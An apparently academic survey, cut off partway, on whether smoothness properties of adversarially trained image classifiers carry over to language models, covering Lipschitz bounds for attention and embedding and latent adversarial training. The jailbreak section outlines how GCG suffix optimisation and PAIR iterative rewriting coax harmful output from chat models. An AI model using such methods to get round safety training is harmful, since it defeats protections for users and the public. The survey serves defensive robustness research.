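# Do the smoothness lessons of adversarially trained image classifiers hold for language models?

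## Smoothness, adversarial training and the three places to perturb a language model

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, someone adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier that had labeled it correctly gives it a different label with high confidence. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs altered, within set limits, to make it fail, so that it learns to handle them correctly. Adversarially trained image classifiers become less sensitive to small input changes, and researchers have tied this gain to measurable properties loosely called smoothness. Since 2024, several groups have applied adversarial training to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to stop people from coaxing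 harmful text out of them.

### Measures of smoothness

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and gives each class $j$ a score $f_j(x)$. It predicts the class with the highest score. During training, a loss $\ell(x)$ measures how badly those scores fit the correct label, and it is large when that label gets a low probability. Smoothness concerns how the scores and the loss change as $x$ changes.

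The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change among points near a given input. For a radius $r$ around $x$,

$$L(x,r)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{|f(x')-f(x)|}{\|x'-x\|},$$

where the double bars measure the size of a change, for instance as ordinary straight-line distance. The constant limits how fast the output can change inside the radius, but it leaves out how close the input already lies to a change of label. It is also hard to compute for a deep network. A search for the worst nearby point gives a figure that may be too low. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound that is usually far too high, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out.

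The input gradient, $\nabla_x \ell(x)$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. An attacker who can move the input by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by roughly $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$, according to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixels, which is why tiny changes to many pixels do so much damage. The estimate is exact only for infinitesimal changes, so it doesn't capture how the loss behaves further away. On a convex region, the Lipschitz constant of a smooth function equals the largest gradient size anywhere in the region, a textbook result restated in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). The gradient can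 therefore be small at $x$ even if the loss rises sharply a short step away. Gradient-based attacks then fail to find harmful inputs that exist nearby, a problem called gradient masking.

Curvature is how quickly the input gradient itself changes as the input moves. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian $H$, whose largest eigenvalue $\nu$ gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most sharply. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate the loss near $x$ by

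$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_x\ell(x),$$

and ask how far an attacker must travel to raise the loss by the amount $c$ at which the label flips. Under this approximation the distance is at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^{2}}}-1\right).$$

Suppose $\|g\|=1$ and $c=1$. With almost no curvature, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. The bound drops to 0.5 at $\nu=4$ and to a third at $\nu=12$, although the gradient at the starting point is the same. Curvature does not measure slope, so a linear score with a large gradient has zero curvature but is still easy to attack. Many image networks are piecewise linear, so the exact second derivatives of their scores are zero almost everywhere, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients a finite step apart instead.

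The margin is how far the score of the chosen answer $c$ lies above the score of the best alternative:

$$m(x)=f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c} f_j(x).$$

The margin doesn't measure how quickly the top score's lead can shrink as the input changes. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving any decision boundary. Brau and colleagues make the strong claim that a large margin gives no information about robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

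A margin and a Lipschitz constant together guarantee that a prediction won't change within a certain distance of the input. Suppose a two-class classifier scores a picture 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the difference between the scores has Lipschitz constant 10 near that picture. Moving the picture by a distance $d$ can shrink the difference of 2 by at most $10d$. "Cat" stays ahead as long as $10d<2$, so the prediction cannot change within distance 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the general version, which takes the smallest such distance over all rival classes and caps it at the radius for which the constant holds. If the constant of 10 is known to hold only out to distance 0.1, the guarantee stops at 0.1. A local constant is worth this cap because a good classifier is nearly constant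 over large regions and changes sharply between them, and a global constant reflects only the sharp parts. In their experiments, the local Lipschitz bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

The safe radius of 0.2 also depends on what the constant of 10 bounds. If it bounds the change in the whole list of scores, measured as straight-line distance, the difference between two scores can change $\sqrt2$ times as fast, and the safe radius is $2/(10\sqrt2)\approx 0.14$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses this form. If it bounds each score separately, one score can fall while the other rises, and the radius is 0.1. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention. Lipschitz constants from different papers are often not comparable for this reason alone.

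### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation radius (the largest size of change the attacker may make), the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

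The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most for each training example. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed examples. For small $\varepsilon$, the inner maximum is about the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the size of the input gradient, so minimizing it tends to shrink the gradient and make the loss smoother with respect to the input.

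Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts somewhere inside the permitted region, often at a random point, and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

Each round computes the input gradient at the current point, takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of its signs, and, if the step has left the permitted region, moves back to the nearest permitted point ($\Pi$ is this projection). After a fixed number of rounds, the training loop updates $\theta$ on the resulting point and goes on to the next batch.

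Only experiments can show whether a few such steps get close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other attacks using only gradients would do no better. The conjecture is unproven, and because the search can miss the worst point, training actually minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues accordingly list adversarial training as a method that raises robustness but does not certify it.

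### Where a perturbation can enter a language model

An image classifier has one obvious place to apply $\delta$, the pixels, but a language model has at least three. When a user enters the prompt "How do bees make wax?", the software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt might give six tokens, counting the question mark. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its token embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns them into new vectors, called latent activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

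A discrete perturbation changes the tokens themselves, by swapping some or adding others. There is no small step between one token and the next. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 extra tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) say in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that searching for the best string arguably takes too much computation to run inside a training loop.

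They therefore perturb the embeddings. If $E(v_i)$ is the vector for the $i$-th token, the attack replaces it with $E(v_i)+\delta_i$, subject to $\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$ for every $i$. These vectors are continuous, so PGD works much as it does on pixels. One difference from images is that the same $\varepsilon$ allows more total movement on a long prompt than on a short one, because the limit applies to each token separately. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the total change in straight-line distance can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

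A latent perturbation is added to the activations at a layer inside the model. If $h$ is the part of the model that turns text into those activations, and $k$ is the part that turns them into output probabilities, the perturbed model computes $k(h(x)+\delta)$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use this form and note that embeddings are in effect the first latent layer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb several layers at once, but only at the token positions of the prompt, not the answer.

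A person typing text can make only discrete perturbations, and not all of those. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a chatbot wraps the user's words in the developer's instructions and formatting, so the user controls only the part in the middle. Typed text can produce only the embedding vectors assigned to tokens, not the points between them. Casper and colleagues observe that real inputs cannot produce every latent state either. They perturb latent states during training in the hope that a model able to withstand this will also withstand text that nobody thought to include in training. They state explicitly that they are not concerned with an attacker who has access to the activations.

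Smoothness measures such as Lipschitz constants, gradients and curvature require an input that can vary continuously. Text is discrete, so researchers have to choose a layer of the language model at which to measure smoothness. Measurements at the embedding layer describe the model's behaviour at points, most of which don't correspond to any sentence.

### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. Two automated attacks recur throughout the literature on defences.

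GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from Zou and colleagues, appends a string of tokens to an unchanged harmful request to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In each of many rounds, it uses gradients to shortlist replacements for those tokens, tests a sample of them on the model and keeps the best.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model writes a readable prompt and revises it based on the target's replies. PAIR needs no access to the target's internals, and a successful run often takes fewer than twenty queries.

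GCG keeps the original prompt fixed and adds a suffix that usually looks like gibberish. PAIR may reword the whole request as a story or an appeal to authority, so there is no natural sense in which the new prompt lies within a small distance of the old one.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Early work judged harmfulness crudely. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so even a nonsense reply can count as a success. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. The best, GPT-4, agreed with the humans 88% of the time. The rule-based judge from the GCG work flagged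 23% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, which they chose for its low rate of false alarms (7%), missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues used a later grader and still estimated, from reading the outputs, that in some cases a majority of its reported successes may have been false. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers can easily come from their choice of judge.

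### Label invariance and output safety

Adversarial training of an image classifier aims for label invariance, meaning that the prediction should stay the same under every small change to the image. This goal is reasonable because small changes do not turn one kind of object into another, so the correct label stays fixed. Yang and colleagues checked this on four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual perturbation radius is 0.031, so a classifier can keep its label constant within that radius of every image without having to give the same input two labels.

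*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that safety training for language models has a different goal, output safety, which means that the model should avoid harmful content whatever the prompt. This requirement has no perturbation radius, so it covers a translation of a harmful request, or the same request in the past tense, as much as a version with one altered token.

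Small changes to a prompt should sometimes change a model's response. Swapping a single noun turns a question about poisoning rats into one about poisoning a relative, which calls for a different response. A model that refused every request would be perfectly constant, with an input gradient and attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. A chat model therefore needs more than smoothness near the training prompts, and such smoothness is not obviously good in every case.

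In image classifiers, robustness is associated with small input gradients, low curvature and margins that are wide relative to the Lipschitz constant. Does training a language model against perturbed tokens, embeddings or activations produce the same properties? Where it does, do those properties help against the prompts that people actually type?

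## What adversarial training does to image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has produced six findings about adversarial training that are specific enough to test on language models. Most date from 2017 to 2021, and later work has confirmed some and qualified others. The experiments mainly use CIFAR-10, which has images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each image. A radius of 8/255 means the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

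### Near-linearity around the input

If the loss were exactly linear near an image, the gradient at that image would predict the effect of every small change. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far real networks depart from this ideal. Their local linearity measure is the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the perturbation radius:

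$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|.$$

For every permitted change $\delta$, the triangle inequality then gives

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

The first term on the right is the change in loss that the gradient predicts, and the second bounds the error in that prediction. Suppose the gradient predicts a change of at most 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, no attack within the radius can raise the loss by more than 0.2. If $\gamma$ is 10, the bound allows a rise of 10.1, so a small gradient alone does not guarantee robustness.

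Both values of $\gamma$ are realistic. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of the PGD attack to find each training example. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and the strongest test attack cut accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and adversarial accuracy was about 46%, with a gain of only 0.2 percentage points from four steps to sixteen. Clean accuracy stayed between 83% and 88%, so it was a poor indicator of robustness.

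Penalizing $\gamma$ directly during training tests whether linearity itself protects a network. A network trained this way, using only two steps to search for the worst linearity error, reached 44.5% adversarial accuracy, whereas two-step adversarial training had reached 0%. On ImageNet at radius 4/255, a version that also penalized the gradient term reached 47.0%, against 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. At 16/255, however, every network tested on ImageNet fell below 8% adversarial accuracy.

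Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found the same pattern in an ImageNet classifier built as a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Adversarial training cut its average linearity error by a factor of about 400. They sampled random changes instead of searching for the worst one, so the figure is not comparable with $\gamma$. The robust network was still far from perfectly linear, and its loss and gradient rose substantially in the direction of an attack.

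### Gradient masking

Gradient masking explains the 0% results for one and two steps. A network can lower its loss on a weak attack by making the loss surface too jagged for the attack to search, while still misclassifying nearby adversarial inputs.

The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the signs of the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) examined networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks' loss bent sharply close to each image, so the gradient there led one-step attacks towards inputs that didn't fool the networks. The researchers still found harmful inputs in other directions by using an attack direction from a different network.

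Qin and colleagues exposed masking with attacks that take more steps, restart from several random points and target each wrong class in turn. Under a weak attack, one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks scored 57.9% and its linearity-penalized counterpart 56.4%. Under the strongest attack, the first scored 49.8% and the second 52.8%. Qin and colleagues read the first network's larger drop as a possible sign that some masking survives even in multi-step adversarial training. Most image studies now use AutoAttack, a fixed suite that combines several gradient attacks with one that needs no gradients, so misleading gradients alone cannot defeat it.

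Single-step training remains attractive because it takes little compute, but it can fail suddenly, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) lists several types of remedy, including random starting points, larger noise, adaptive step sizes and penalties that favour local linearity. Random starts do not reliably prevent the failure. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training with a random start still collapsed in one of three runs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw the same failure on ImageNet, where a network with 52% accuracy against FGSM had under 10% against 100-step PGD.

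*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of such a collapse. Adversarial accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches and found that, across one such interval, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%, so that attack gave no warning of the collapse.

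According to Pan, the masking can arise when a change to the last layer widens the margins without altering any prediction. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so short attacks stall where the loss is nearly flat, while longer ones still reach the decision boundary. A small gradient and a wide margin can therefore indicate masking as well as robustness. Margins were still informative before the collapse, because the images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

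### Input gradients and curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature in the same network before and after adversarial fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of adversarial examples better than comparing two networks trained from scratch. Averaged over 100 test images, curvature fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. Lower curvature also made simple attacks nearly as effective as complex ones. At radius 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. If a network is robust because its loss is nearly linear, we would expect a small gap like this between weak and strong attacks.

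Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared three versions of their ImageNet transformer. They trained the first normally, the second adversarially, and the third only on unaltered images, with a penalty on the size of the input gradient.

| | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack (4/255) | 0% | 51.6% | 56.1% |
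| Mean size of input gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mean curvature (norm of the Hessian) | about $10^6$ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Mean linearity error | $3.6\times10^{-3}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | $8.2\times10^{-6}$ |

Adversarial training shrank the average gradient about ninetyfold and the average curvature about a millionfold. The values varied greatly between images, with standard deviations larger than the means in the three lower rows. Within a single publicly available adversarially trained transformer, the average gradient was about seven times larger on images where a PGD attack succeeded than on those where it failed.

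The network in the middle column is the best evidence that small gradients cause robustness rather than merely accompany it, because it was trained without adversarial examples. The result depends on the architecture. In a different network, the same penalty gave 30.0% adversarial accuracy with a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) but only 6.8% with the piecewise-linear ReLU function. In a similar experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalizing curvature directly gave 36.3% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training.

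Training a network so that its gradients line up with the edges in each image can also make it somewhat robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this without penalizing the size of the gradients, and their network reached 35.0%.

The two robust networks in the table have almost the same gradient size and curvature at the test images, yet one is 4.5 percentage points more robust. A short distance from those images, along the direction of an attack, the curvature of the gradient-penalized network rose well above that of the adversarially trained one. Comparing models by gradient or curvature therefore requires measurements throughout the perturbation radius as well as at the original inputs.

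Evidence on local Lipschitz constants is less direct. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed guaranteed upper bounds on these constants for two small digit classifiers, one of which was made robust with a penalty on its derivatives, not adversarial training. At every radius, the upper bound was smaller for the robust classifier, and fewer attacks on it succeeded.

### Optimisation in the weights

A loss that is smooth in the input can still be rough in the model's weights, which training adjusts. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) traced this roughness to the inner maximum of the training objective, which selects the permitted input with the highest loss for the current weights. A tiny change in the weights can cause a very different input to be selected, which makes the gradient jump.

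Liu and colleagues use the example of a model with one weight $\theta$, an input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. If an attacker can shift $x$ by up to 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when $\theta$ is positive and 0.4 when $\theta$ is negative. At $\theta=0$ the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is half the input, so the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as $\theta$ goes from negative to positive. If the attacker can shift $x$ by up to 1.2, the slopes are $-0.1$ and $1.1$. The worst-case loss then rises in both directions from $\theta=0$, so training settles there and the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that this always happens to linear classifiers once the allowed shift is large enough.

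For nonlinear models they derived a bound on how much the weight gradient of the adversarial loss $\mathcal L_\varepsilon$ can differ between two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon B.$$

Here $A$ bounds how fast the ordinary weight gradient changes with the weights, and $B$ bounds how fast it changes with the input. In ordinary training the radius $\varepsilon$ is zero, so nearby weights have similar gradients. In adversarial training the term $2\varepsilon B$ remains however close the two weight settings are, and it grows with the radius.

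Their CIFAR-10 experiments agreed with this account. Networks trained at larger radii ended in sharper minima, and their gradients did not shrink to near zero by the end of training. Moving the weights in the sharpest direction changed the adversarial examples far more than moving them in a random one. To address this, Liu and colleagues started with a small radius and increased it gradually. For one CIFAR-10 network, this cut the error on clean images from 28.3% to 23.6% and left the error under attack almost unchanged.

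Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) narrowed the theoretical claim in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, since the bound allows a jump but doesn't prove that one happens at every setting of the weights. If the worst input moves gradually as the weights change, the adversarial loss is locally smooth. In a two-class linear model, the worst input moves gradually around a circle when the limit is on straight-line distance. When each pixel has a separate limit, the worst input is at a corner of a box and jumps to another corner whenever a weight changes sign.

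Their analysis also suggests that making the loss flatter with respect to the input may make its gradient less stable as the weights change. Where the loss has a flat peak inside the permitted region, a small change in the weights can move the top of the peak a long way.

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) extended the result to attacks that alter only a few pixels but may change them drastically. The worst input can jump further under this limit, and the loss was rougher than under the usual limits. Training with a one-step attack left 0% adversarial accuracy, while training with a 20-step attack reached 36.2%. The one-step attack chose the wrong pixels, so adjusting only the step size did not solve the problem. Softening the training labels and balancing clean against adversarial performance in the loss smoothed the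 loss surface and prevented the collapse in accuracy.

Adversarial training can run into difficulty when the loss is too flat, as well as when it is rough. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of weights from earlier in training. Along the straight line between them, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by about three quarters. The loss was so flat in that direction that training barely pushed the weights back towards the robust ones. Resetting the weights to the running average when robustness dropped, together with a modified loss, prevented collapse in every run and gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

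### The cost in clean accuracy

In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, adversarial training lowered one network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 79.4%. A wider network's accuracy fell less, from 94.6% to 87.3%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard with a separate track for each dataset and type of perturbation. They were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The ImageNet figure is the most dependable, because Bunzel found an exact architectural match for every model in that track. About half of all the comparisons used a related architecture, and restricting CIFAR-100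 to exact matches reduced its gap to 14.0 points.

The best robust models lose less clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% adversarial accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model of any kind. In two of the four tracks, one robust model beat its matched baseline, by 0.4 points each time.

Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. The theoretical argument that it must relies on features that each predict the label only weakly. A classifier can become very accurate by combining many of them, but an attacker who can slightly alter every feature can make them all favor the wrong label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the resulting theorem informally: for some data distributions, every robust classifier must ignore those features and accept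 lower accuracy. The theorem does not establish whether photographs follow such a distribution.

Accuracy and robustness may not conflict. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes imply that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust at the usual perturbation radius. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a related objection by Stutz and colleagues, who distinguish attacks that produce realistic inputs from attacks that produce unrealistic ones, and on that basis deny that there is a conflict.

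Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the best robust classifier for two-class problems with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered data. They proved that if the robust classifier's decision boundary can have any shape, it lies within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the Bayes boundary, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough. They credit Nakkiran with the earlier proposal that the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from classifiers that are too simple.

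This limits the tradeoff without eliminating it, and the distance between boundaries doesn't measure how many images are misclassified. The finite-data version also needs an enormous sample, whose size must grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the formula gives more than $10^{4600}$ images. A smaller sample might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An accurate and robust image classifier may therefore well exist but be unattainable with current training methods and data.

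### Perturbations outside the training limits

The training objective covers changes up to one radius, measured in one way. The transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues adversarially trained at a radius of 4/255 had 72.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, 67.4% at 2/255 and 56.1% at 4/255. At larger radii, its accuracy against PGD declined smoothly towards zero.

Training against one type of perturbation may not protect against another, because each type can allow changes that the other does not. CIFAR-10's two standard limits, with colour values from 0 to 1, are an example. The first allows every value to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The second allows a total straight-line distance of 0.5. An attacker under the second limit can spend the whole distance on a single value, changing it by sixteen times as much as the first limit allows. An attacker under the first limit can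 change all 3,072 values at once, for a total distance of about 1.7, more than three times the second limit. Training within either limit therefore leaves out some changes that the other allows. The sparse attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied also exceed the first limit. A network might still be more robust than its training required, so the evidence for this part of the claim is weaker than the evidence about size.

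Single-step training can give the narrowest robustness of all, since a collapsed network fails against stronger attacks even within its training radius.

### Six claims to test on language models

1. Adversarially trained networks are nearly linear around their inputs.
2. Apparent smoothness can be gradient masking, which stronger attacks expose.
3. Adversarial training shrinks input gradients and curvature.
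4. The loss becomes smoother in the input but harder to optimise in the weights.
5. Robustness costs clean accuracy, at least with current methods and data.
6. Robustness holds mainly for the type and size of perturbation used in training.

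## Mathematical results on transformers and embedding perturbations

For a chat model, a guarantee based on a margin and a Lipschitz constant would rule out every jailbreak that changes the prompt by less than a known amount. Computing that amount requires a Lipschitz constant for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Attention, the operation that updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, is the hardest part to bound.

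### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Suppose a layer receives the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one for each of $n$ tokens. For token $i$, attention computes a score for every token $j$, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x_i^{\top}Ax_j)}{\sum_k \exp(x_i^{\top}Ax_k)},\qquad \text{output}_i=V\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Here $A$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and the softmax turns scores into weights. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this form of self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

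In the simplest case, each token is one number and $A=V=1$. If three tokens have the values $0$, $s$ and $-s$, the first token weights all three equally, so its output is their average, 0. If its value moves slightly away from 0, the weights shift towards one of the other two tokens, and the output changes at a rate of $(1+2s^2)/3$. That rate is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. In general, the rate depends on how widely the tokens are spread, which has no upper limit if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

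Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that scores tokens by the squared distance between them. This version does have a global Lipschitz constant, but their bound on it grows with the number of tokens $n$, roughly as $\sqrt n\log n$.

Ordinary attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the length of its input vectors is bounded by some $R$, and in practice it is. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) points out that transformers normalize the vectors before attention, so $R$ depends only on learned parameters. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) adds that the set of real inputs is finite and therefore bounded. So the lack of a global constant is not a danger in itself, and the useful quantity is the constant for vectors of length at most $R$.

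### Sensitivity grows with prompt length

Chat models use masked attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. For this case Castin and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant on vectors of length at most $R$ satisfies

$$L\le\sqrt3\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n}.$$

The norms $\|V\|$ and $\|A\|$ are the largest factors by which the two matrices can stretch a vector. Input and output changes are measured as straight-line distances over all $n$ token vectors together. For long prompts the bound grows as $\sqrt n$, so making a long prompt a hundred times longer makes the bound ten times larger.

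This growth rate cannot be improved in the worst case. If half the tokens put nearly all their attention weight on a single token, moving that token by a distance $t$ moves $n/2$ outputs by about $t$ each, for a total distance of about $t\sqrt{n/2}$. For unmasked attention with $V$ equal to the identity, Castin and colleagues proved that the constant is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ up to a certain prompt length. They estimated that length for two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, and found it far longer than any real prompt. Some long prompts still don't amplify small perturbations. In the same setting, a prompt that repeats one vector has a local constant of 1 at any length.

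Real text falls between these extremes. Castin and colleagues ran extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news stories through BERT and GPT-2, and computed the local constant of individual attention layers. It grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, or about threefold for a hundredfold increase in length. On inputs they constructed to be sensitive, it grew at the full $\sqrt n$ rate. In the pretrained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew even faster than $\sqrt n$ on real text, apparently because longer extracts had larger vectors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed. Chat models accept prompts far longer than 100 tokens, so the $n^{1/4}$ rate may not hold for them.

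Longer prompts weaken a guarantee in two ways. The Lipschitz constant grows, which shrinks the safe distance, and the attacker's total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ increases. Together, these effects make the guaranteed radius per token 100 times smaller when the prompt becomes 100 times longer, or about 32 times smaller if the Lipschitz constant grows at the rate seen on real text.

Those figures are for one layer. The product of the layers' constants, which bounds the whole network, grows much faster with length. GPT-2 has 12 attention layers, and if each contributes a factor of $\sqrt n$, making the prompt 100 times longer multiplies the product by $10^{12}$. A guarantee derived from such a loose bound would cover only tiny changes to a long prompt.

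These bounds also compare inputs with the same number of tokens $n$. A GCG attack appends tokens to the prompt, so the bounds do not directly apply to the original and attacked prompts.

### Penalizing a local bound

Castin and colleagues' bound depends on the sizes of the matrices and vectors but ignores the attention weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that includes them. Let $p$ be the list of weights that one token gives to the others, with largest value $p_{(1)}$ and second-largest $p_{(2)}$. They proved that the sensitivity of the softmax at $p$ is at most

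$$g(p)=p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big).$$

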